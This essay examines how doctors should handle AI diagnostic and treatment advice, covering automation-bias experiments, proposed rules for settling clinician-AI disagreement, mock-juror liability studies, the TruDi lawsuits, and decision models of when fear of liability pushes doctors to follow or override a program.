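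For the dermatologist, adjustive support might mean earlier photographs of the same lesion and a note that the patient takes drugs that suppress the immune system. This support cannot suggest the wrong disease to her, but she also loses whatever a good suggestion would have added. Richard and colleagues' own review found that diagnostic support improved doctors' performance in most trials. However, those trials mainly tested systems built on guidelines. Of 60 machine-learning systems for infectious diseases, only three had gone through clinical trials.

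Their scheme also does not resolve the hardest case. It permits programs to make recommendations on tasks where they outperform every expert, but on those tasks the expert is least likely to spot a wrong recommendation.

### Disagreeing with a machine

A clinic that wants suggested diagnoses has to decide what happens when the doctor rejects one. Many clinicians think of the program as a colleague giving a second opinion. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a study of clinicians who look for melanoma, one GP said having AI was "just like having another person in the room". The participants differed on whether the AI was more expert than they were, equally expert or less expert.

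Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that the comparison fails when the two opinions conflict. Two physicians who have seen the same evidence count as equals, so a disagreement should make each less confident, and the one in charge has to justify her final choice. She can do this because her colleague has reasons, and the two can go through the evidence until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test.

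A program's answer is based on correlations in its training data, not on reasons. Even when a method shows which features affected the answer, the doctor has to interpret them using her own assumptions. If she adjusted the settings until the output looked sensible, she would only be confirming what she already believed. She therefore has to justify her choice without the means to do so, because she cannot verify the advice or show where it went wrong.

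Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If an autonomous diagnostic program contradicts a doctor's initial diagnosis, she has to get a second opinion from another physician. If the two diagnoses match, she can go ahead.

Kempt and Nagel argue that a program's track record can decide a disagreement with a doctor but cannot resolve it. They are answering the objection that a program with a good enough record should be followed, much as doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. They imagine a colleague who disagrees with the doctor and dies before explaining why. In their view, the doctor could not just adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it. But his written report would still be evidence about the patient, and she could act on it if she took responsibility for doing so. The same seems true of a program's output.

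A calculation shows how much extra work the rule would create and what it would miss. Suppose the clinic sees 10,000 moles and melanomas, the dermatologist alone correctly classifies 85% of them and the program 95%, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 8,075 | 425 |
| Dermatologist wrong | 1,425 | 75 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the dermatologist and the system agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They disagree on 1,850 lesions a year, which would take a second dermatologist 308 hours to review. Of the 8,150 answers on which they agree, only 75 (0.9%) are wrong.

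Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying too. Two parties can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, so a doctor who cannot see how the program reached the same conclusion as hers doesn't know how much weight to give the match. By that reasoning, every case needs another physician, which would take 1,667 hours here and cancel any saving.

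The objection seems too strong for moles and melanomas, because agreement between two independent and fairly accurate readers is good evidence even if neither explains anything. But it is right for rare tumours, where the program's answer is always wrong. If the dermatologist agrees with the program, both are wrong, and the wrong diagnosis stands under the rule of disagreement. If both answer "harmless mole", for example, the patient goes home. The rule is certain to bring in a second physician only if the dermatologist suspects something other than a mole or melanoma, because the program's answer will then always differ from hers.

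The doctor's diagnosis also has to be independent of the program's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a doctor might look at the program's diagnosis first and fit her own to it. To prevent this, they suggest a system that responds only after she has entered her diagnosis, or an appeal to physicians' professional ethics.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, question whether a disagreement must always be settled in favour of one side. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, the doctor prefers close monitoring, and the clinical guidelines don't settle it. The program can draw on the outcomes of many similar patients, but the doctor has heard this patient's fears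 about bleeding. Both may be partly right, or both wrong. Both are wrong, for example, when a dermatologist calls a rare tumour a melanoma and a program calls it a mole. Discussing which of them to believe would then miss the diagnosis.

Doctors tend to say they would seek a third opinion when they disagree with an AI, though they are much less cautious in experiments. In *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, a survey of 163 physicians, 53% would request a third opinion if the AI was as accurate as they were, and only one physician would side with the AI. If the AI was more accurate, 68% would request a third opinion and 11% would side with it.

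### The case against ultimate responsibility

Official guidelines often say that a human should have ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. In *Percentages and reasons*, Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024) take this to mean that the end user is responsible for countering the system's errors. They argue that a physician who uses an opaque program often lacks the knowledge to do that.

Their argument distinguishes two kinds of evidence. The pattern of a lesion is direct evidence of melanoma. A reliable colleague's opinion is indirect evidence, because it suggests that he has seen something that supports it, and the doctor can ask him what. She cannot ask an opaque program, so she has only its success rate to go on.

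A physician needs context to interpret a success rate, and she has far more of it for her own rate than for the program's. She knows whether she is tired and whether a case looks like one from a textbook. But a case that is easy for her may be very hard for the program. Herrmann and colleagues mention an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly as a manhole cover with 99% confidence. The physician has not seen the training data, so she can't tell when a patient differs from it. Some differences, such as those caused by another camera, may be invisible to her.

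They call the resulting conflict rationally irresolvable, which goes too far for familiar cases. Their example uses the accuracies in the table above, 95% for the program and 85% for the dermatologist. A dermatologist who always gave way to the program would be right in 1,425 of the 1,850 disagreements, or 77%. But she would also send home every patient with a rare tumour that the program classifies as a mole. To know when to overrule the program, she would have to know which cases are unfamiliar to it.

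Herrmann and colleagues accept that the expert can set the program's output aside when her diagnosis depends on information the program did not have, such as the feel of a hard lump under the skin. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to a radiologist who sees only the image given to the program than to a dermatologist with the patient in the room.

Explanations solve only part of the problem. A heat map colours the areas of an image that influenced the program's answer. If it highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour, the program may have made a bizarre error or found a real connection that medicine has not yet discovered, and the doctor cannot tell which. In heart surgery, the surgeon may not even have time to look at an explanation. Herrmann and colleagues mention a program under development that recommends stitching patterns for repairing a heart valve, a decision the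 surgeon makes within minutes.

They want research into how much responsibility the user should bear in each type of use. Manufacturers and health institutions are the obvious candidates to bear the rest. The physician would still be responsible for a careless examination, but others could no longer treat her as the safeguard against errors she cannot detect.

### Do experts notice wrong advice?

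Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and early medical experiments found the same pattern. Richard and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Tsai and others in which 30 hospital residents judged cardiology cases. Correct computer suggestions improved their accuracy, and incorrect ones reduced it. In a 2013 study of 50 radiologists reading 180 mammograms, Povyakalo and others found that computer prompts helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones miss more cancers.

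The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

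| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table has no figures for reading without suggestions, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions improving accuracy.

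Most of the automated advice doctors now get comes as fluent prose, and they have heard a lot about its errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether knowing about the errors protects them, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. The other 22 got unaltered suggestions.

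Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the flawed group. The flawed group received sound advice in three of its six cases, so if these averages cover all six, the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large.

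These physicians met most of the five conditions. They were qualified, had more than 12 minutes per case and could ignore the advice. About 70% in each group chose to consult it, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary in NEJM Clinician. But they had no patient to examine and no sign of which suggestions to distrust.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than with none, but other studies suggest this can happen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the mostly wrong scores also made clinicians less accurate than they were without a program.

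Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it would be from a good product. It affected 30% of the later images in Dratsch and half of the cases for Qazi's flawed group. That inflates the total harm but may understate the danger of a single error, because people who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes have reason to be suspicious, whereas the dermatologist may see 50 good suggestions between two rare tumours.

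### Which remedies work?

The most obvious remedy is to have the expert judge before she sees the advice, which would also provide the independent opinion that Kempt and Nagel's rule requires. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people choosing lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. They compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think for themselves, including one that required a first answer before showing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced but did not eliminate acceptance of wrong suggestions, and people liked them less.

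Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried the same order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first seems to make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. That may still be enough for a rare tumour, if she recognised it at first sight. The order also has the benefit of leaving a record of her own judgment, which may matter to a jury.

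*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a smaller interview-based study, had similar results. Clinicians who already had a plan usually took AI information that matched it as confirmation, while a few who had not yet made a plan adopted the AI's plan.

Showing experts the program's reasons has a weaker record. The review that cites the study of 223 professionals concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) is closer to the case of the rare tumour. Physicians gave a diagnosis, tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and tried a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. The estimates are too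 imprecise to tell how large the effect was. One odds ratio was 46, with an interval from 6 to 5,868. The physicians rated the biased answers lower, so some apparently sensed a problem without finding the right diagnosis.

Showing the system's confidence can help or harm, depending on whether that confidence is accurate. Tsai's residents followed suggestions more often when the computer reported high confidence, so they may be more likely to accept a wrong tumour classification reported at 99%. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, tried to make the number more meaningful with a model that assigns a probability to every option on a list. Its calibration error was up to ten times smaller than that of a version that answered in text. But the probabilities of the listed options still add up to one, so a disease missing from the list gets no probability.

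A 2026 trial took its warning signal from outside the program that gave the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, as in Qazi's design. The other group first read how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and then saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light beside each piece of advice. Each rating was the average of those given by three language models from different families.

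The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the size of the drop that flawed advice caused in Qazi's trial, although the two trials used different models and participants. Nobody knows which of the two components produced the gain. The method is weak on unfamiliar cases, because three models that learned from similar material may all approve the same mistake and turn the light green.

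Everyone in Qazi's trial had received 20 hours of training, so the trial shows that this much training is not sufficient protection, but it does not show whether the training helped. Training may do more to help experts use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning in one earlier randomised study, and that the benefits may be larger when physicians also get AI training.

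Duin meant something more specific than general AI literacy. His driver uses one particular parking sensor and learns where it fails. A dermatologist could learn where a program fails in the same way, by practising on stored cases and seeing the right answer after each one, as long as the cases include diseases that the program cannot name. A set with only moles and melanomas might instead teach the dermatologist to trust the program too much. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, which were meant to make them trust the system.

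### The moral crumple zone

If experts often fail to notice wrong advice, keeping them in the decision may give an institution someone to blame more than someone to prevent errors. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops this worry. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but she argues that a human operator who absorbs the blame protects the technological system. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public attention focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them so little practice.

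Some doctors expect to be held responsible when an AI recommendation is wrong. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that "it's still going to be the doctor" who answers for the error.

The pattern Elish describes does not mean that every operator who gets the blame is innocent. Rafaela Vasquez, for example, was not watching the road. The pattern is not inevitable either, since the clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals. The five conditions help to show how much of the blame an operator deserves. A dermatologist who has ten minutes, the patient in front of her and a clear statement of what the program can name is at fault if she approves its advice without looking. If she has only two minutes and a photograph, much of the blame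 belongs to the clinic.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can cite the human overseer as a reason to adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise justify, and the people who chose the algorithm escape scrutiny.

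*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) provides evidence on the other side. It examines how staff screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had caused the system to display wrong scores for some calls. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The decisions were real rather than experimental, and the staff had their own information about each family. That fits the second of the five conditions, but the finding is less applicable to a radiologist who has only the image.

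Green's claim that oversight mostly fails is therefore too general, but his remedy does not depend on it. He wants an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed overseers can do their job, before using it. The clinic could gather such evidence from stored cases by mixing known rare tumours with ordinary lesions, showing half of its dermatologists the program's actual advice, and counting how many tumours each group recognised. If the group with the advice recognised fewer, the clinic could no longer cite its dermatologists as the safeguard.

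## Is the expert blamed for following advice or for overriding it?

Suppose the dermatologist reads "harmless mole" on her screen, agrees, and sends home a patient who has the rare tumour. If the patient sues her, the patient generally has to prove negligence, not just a wrong diagnosis. This means showing that the doctor owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

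Whether the doctor breached her duty depends on the standard of care. US courts traditionally compared a doctor's skill and knowledge with what other physicians normally have, and some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual model of due care as a conscientious average doctor in the same situation. A doctor who follows medical guidelines has a stronger defence, though not a complete one. Causation can be just as hard to prove, because an aggressive tumour, for example, might have killed the patient even if it had been diagnosed early. France, Italy and many US states therefore allow compensation for a "loss of chance", the reduction in the patient's probability of recovery.

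An expert can follow or override advice that is right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The expert follows it | No harm and no lawsuit | Harm; was it reasonable to rely on the advice? |
| The expert overrides it | Harm; was it reasonable to reject the advice? | No harm and no lawsuit |

A dermatologist who overrides a program's diagnosis of "harmless mole" and finds a tumour will never have to defend her decision in court. Courts therefore see overrides almost only when the program was right, so their cases are a poor sample for judging whether doctors should override it.

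### Overriding a correct alert

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues tested how potential jurors judge such cases in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and was sued. They then answered one question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

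In one case, a brain bleed left the patient with irreversible brain damage, and in the other, lung cancer killed the patient. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but the information about the AI varied. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
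|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears contain an abnormality | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who overrode a correct alert was judged more harshly than one who missed the same abnormality without AI, by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong did not clearly reduce the blame, since the small differences from the version without AI could be due to chance.

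Some of this penalty may be reasonable. An alert gives a radiologist a reason to look again, and a radiologist who dismisses it has ignored more evidence than one who never received it. But in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says he suspects that people also think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". The brain-bleed case supports him, because the penalty disappeared once participants learned that half of the alerts were false. The cancer case offers less support, since the same information lowered the share siding with the patient by only 5.6 percentage points, which could be chance in groups of about 136 people.

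*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios on 23 November 2026, brought these figures to wider attention. It describes the 2025 experiment, so it adds no new evidence about the size of the penalty.

The same research group published a follow-up study in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Its 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke whose radiologist overrode a correct alert for a brain bleed. According to AJMC (2026), a US health-care journal, the patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the alert; in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after the alert. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after two. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers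 medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but these percentages give an increase of about 41%.

The second reading did not help the patient in this story, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times, but it apparently convinced participants that the radiologist had taken the alert seriously. Reading twice may help real patients, because doctors who look for themselves before consulting the AI tend to judge more independently of it.

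Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but should lower liability. A clinic that does not pay for the extra time saves money but leaves its doctors with a weaker defence.

### Rejecting a recommended treatment

Many disagreements are about treatment rather than diagnosis. Legal scholars had argued that a doctor who follows AI advice to depart from standard care takes on more legal risk, since the law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction with a sample of US adults in March 2020.

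After exclusions, the study had 1,356 participants. They read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend drug doses. The system recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

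Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included the physicians because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles a malpractice case, while American juries weigh the testimony of experts hired by each side.

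| AI recommends | Doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | accepts | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose | rejects | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose | accepts | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose | rejects | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' rating for accepting a nonstandard dose as 60.07, an obvious misprint; the differences it reports imply about 6.1.)

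Every group gave its lowest average rating to doctors who rejected the AI's recommendation of standard care. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it got similar ratings in the later experiment, while in the 2020 experiment those who accepted it were rated slightly higher. The scholars' prediction therefore failed in these samples, since doctors who followed the AI's advice to depart from standard care were not rated clearly lower than doctors who rejected that advice.

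A doctor who rejects a standard recommendation departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the low rating mixes two effects. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of overriding the AI. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose was rated 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it, a penalty of 1.2 points for overriding. The penalty was also 1.2 points among doctors who gave the nonstandard dose. Among US adults in 2023, both penalties were only 0.4 points.

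Tobia and colleagues had expected the legal incentive to accept advice to grow as AI became more common. The two US surveys used different companies and slightly different questions, so the fall may not reflect a real change in attitudes. But it doesn't support the idea that jurors are becoming less forgiving of doctors who disagree with AI. By 2023, even the lowest US average was above the middle of the scale.

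The German physicians were more lenient overall, perhaps because they were judging a fellow doctor. They also rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. An expert witness with the same attitude could help a doctor who gave an unusual treatment on a program's advice.

### From mock juries to courts

These participants read a short story and answered online and alone, whereas a real jury hears witnesses for days and has to reach a verdict together. Each side would probably call an expert, one defending the AI's advice and the other attacking it, and nobody knows which expert would be more persuasive. Tacconelli and colleagues also told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest point to prove in court.

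The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing versions of a case than for predicting verdicts. When the radiologist used no AI, 56.3% of participants sided with the patient, but patients would not necessarily win 56.3% of such trials. Most claims settle before trial, although Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. The German physicians came from four university hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice disputes than court-appointed experts.

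Real cases could eventually settle some of these questions, but there are few so far. KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) interviews Richard Anderson, head of The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States. He warns that doctors put themselves at legal risk if they follow AI advice that departs from the standard of care, a prediction that failed in the dosage experiments. As an insurer, he knows how lawyers argue malpractice claims, but he has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits to base the warning on.

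People may blame the doctor first even when others contributed to the error. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the human operator controls how the technology is used. The clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey gave organisations more of the responsibility, but they were judging members of their own profession.

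### The TruDi lawsuits

Two patients in Texas are suing over a navigation system called TruDi, which surgeons use in operations on the nose and sinuses. It combines scans with instrument tracking to show surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021, its seller, Acclarent, announced AI features that help identify parts of the anatomy and suggest a path between two points, but the surgeon still moves the instrument.

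Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Both suffered a stroke and an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic article *When Medical AI Reaches the Court*, Ralph alleges that TruDi gave her surgeon inaccurate information about the position of his instruments. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system less reliable. Futurism's *Cut Carotids* reports that her suit also accuses the company of accepting "only 80 percent accuracy" as a goal for some of the new technology.

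Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. In Fernihough's case, in federal court in Fort Worth, it says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it, according to MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety*. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any of the alleged injuries. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations, according to its report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

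Of the four outcomes, Ralph alleges the one in which the expert, here a surgeon, followed wrong information. He may not be a defendant, because the AI Incident Database (2026) links to a January 2025 motion in her suit that calls him a "nonparty". This does not show that he acted reasonably, since a patient can have many reasons for choosing whom to sue, but the patient in this case did sue the company.

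No court has decided whether the AI contributed to either injury. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's request in a dispute over the blacked-out parts of documents. Such documents may matter a great deal because they could show what the company had tested and what it told surgeons about the system's limits. A surgeon who relied on a position he had no reason to doubt has a much better defence than one who ignored a written warning.

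An insurance coverage dispute has reached a similar stage. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth Group used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for care that patients still needed. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over some of the documents the plaintiffs had requested. The requests covered how staff used the algorithm, what training they received and who supervised them, which would help show whether staff could realistically overrule it.

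### What fear of a lawsuit would make a doctor do

Wei and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to ask what a doctor would do if she cared only about her own liability. They begin with an "Oracle", their name for a program that gives an answer without an explanation. Let *p* be the probability that its advice is right and *L* the doctor's loss if she is held fully liable.

If she follows right advice or overrides wrong advice, she loses nothing. If she overrides right advice, she loses L. If she follows wrong advice, she loses a smaller or equal amount, *S*, because she can argue that the program's agreement shows she was careful, or that the manufacturer should pay for a defective product. Her expected losses are

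following: (1 − p) × S

overriding: p × L.

Her expected loss is lower if she follows the advice whenever p is greater than S / (S + L). If she bears the whole loss for following wrong advice, S equals L and the threshold is 50%. If she bears half, the threshold is one third. If the manufacturer bears all of it, she minimizes her own loss by following even advice that is almost never right. If the program is right in 95% of cases, L = 100 and S = 50, her expected loss is 2.5 for following and 95 for overriding. Wei and colleagues conclude that opaque programs encourage a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors make decisions to protect themselves from lawsuits rather than to help the patient.

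The model's result depends heavily on treating p as the same for every patient. The model leaves out what the doctor learns by examining the patient, so she can only choose between always following the advice and always overriding it. Letting p stand for her own estimate in each case makes the formula more realistic and the problem more specific. Suppose she thinks a piece of advice has only a 30% chance of being right. If S and L are both 100, her expected loss is 70 if she follows it and 30 if she overrides it, so she overrides. If S is only 25 and L is still 100, her expected loss from following falls to 17.5, so she follows advice that she believes is probably wrong.

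How far S is below L in practice is uncertain. In the radiology experiment, an AI that also missed the abnormality did not clearly protect the doctor unless participants learned how rarely it missed one. Wei and colleagues point out that patients may sue the doctor because a defect is hard to prove, and cite a study that found only 547 product-liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. The EU's new product-liability rules should make such claims easier, which could lower S and, on this model, strengthen the temptation to follow the advice.

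### Does an explanation restore the doctor's judgement?

The model's other program, an "AI Colleague", explains its answers. Wei and colleagues assume that the doctor is then fully liable for any mistake, because she could have judged the reasoning. She can follow every answer, with an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, or assess each one independently.

Independent assessment works better if the explanations are good and the doctor is careful. The model gives explainability a value *E* and the doctor's diligence a value *k*, both between 0 and 1. She catches a wrong answer with probability k × p × E, and mistakenly rejects a right one with probability (1 − k) × (1 − p × E). Her expected loss from independent assessment is therefore

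(1 − kpE)(1 − p)L + (1 − k)(1 − pE)pL.

The first part comes from errors that she misses, and the other from correct answers that she rejects. Setting the total equal to (1 − p) × L gives the diligence above which assessing the answers is worthwhile:

k = (1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE].

| Quality of the explanation (E) | Diligence needed if the program is right in 70% of cases | Diligence needed if it is right in 95% |
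|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Wei and colleagues stress that when explanations are perfect, even a fairly careless doctor does better by thinking for herself. When explanations are imperfect and the program is accurate, however, only a very diligent doctor reduces her liability by assessing the answers. Most doctors are then safer following the program blindly, much as they are with the Oracle.

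The formula for catching errors is also an assumption. In it, a doctor gets better at spotting wrong answers as the program's overall accuracy rises. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect this, and a doctor who rarely sees errors may well stop looking for them.

The assumption that an explanation makes the doctor fully liable is more troubling for the rare tumour. Wei and colleagues would hold the manufacturer responsible if an explanation misrepresented how the program reached its answer and a diligent doctor could not have noticed. But an explanation that the program chose "harmless mole" because of the lesion's colour and smooth edge might be entirely accurate. The program erred because the disease was missing from its training data, which the explanation need not mention. Under the model, the dermatologist would be fully liable for trusting the explanation, and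 the developer could reduce its own liability by adding explanations without adding the missing disease.

### When the patient is unlike the training data

The legal risk of overriding also depends on what the program advised. In the radiology experiments, overriding meant dismissing an alert. If the program instead calls the rare tumour a harmless mole, overriding means ordering a biopsy, which usually does little harm even if it proves unnecessary.

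Suppose a lawsuit over a needless biopsy would cost the dermatologist 1, and one over a missed tumour 50. She should then order a biopsy whenever the chance of a dangerous lesion exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Fear of liability pushes her towards finding the tumour if she suspects it at all. But the rare tumour alone makes up 2% of the clinic's lesions, so a doctor who thought only about lawsuits might order biopsies for nearly everyone. Bernstein has the same worry about radiology, where doctors may order extra scans that raise costs and make patients anxious.

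Treatment is different because either choice can seriously harm the patient. Suppose a program recommends the standard dose for a patient younger than anyone in its training data. The doctor thinks the dose is too high and gives less, and the cancer spreads. She has rejected both the AI's advice and standard care, the combination that every group in the dosage experiments rated lowest. Following the recommendation would have been legally safer even if she had good reason to doubt it.

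Her best defence would be evidence that the program was unreliable for such patients. The brain-bleed experiment suggests that jurors may listen to such evidence, but a general error rate could mislead them. If the program gave few false alerts on familiar patients, she would look careless for overriding it on an unfamiliar one. Conversely, a low rate of missed abnormalities could excuse a dermatologist who accepted the program's answer of "harmless mole" for a tumour that it always gets wrong. The court would need the error rate for patients like this one, or an admission from the developer that nobody has measured it.

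The doctor can also record why she disagreed. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A lawyer can then easily prove that she overrode an alert, but her reasons may be lost unless she wrote them down. A note that the lump had doubled in size in a month, or that the patient was younger than the patients the program was trained on, would let a court judge the decision by what she knew at the time.

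The American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 that calls for liability protection also for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. In the model's terms, protecting only doctors who follow faulty advice lowers S and gives them a reason to follow advice they distrust. Reducing L for overriding by the same proportion would remove this legal reason to favour the program's judgement over their own.

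## Does the law treat advice differently from a decision?

Malpractice law applies after somebody has been harmed. Other laws impose duties beforehand, and several are less strict for a system that only advises, so a developer has a reason to label its product "for advice only". Under EU and UK data protection law, the duties depend on how people use the output, regardless of the label. The EU's AI Act and US medical device law depend more on the developer's intended use for the system. The label would still make little difference to the skin-lesion service, because both laws regulate programs that diagnose from photographs, whether or not a doctor makes the final decision.

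### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The article appears not to cover advice. If a bank clerk reads a credit score and then refuses a loan, the clerk seems to have made the decision.

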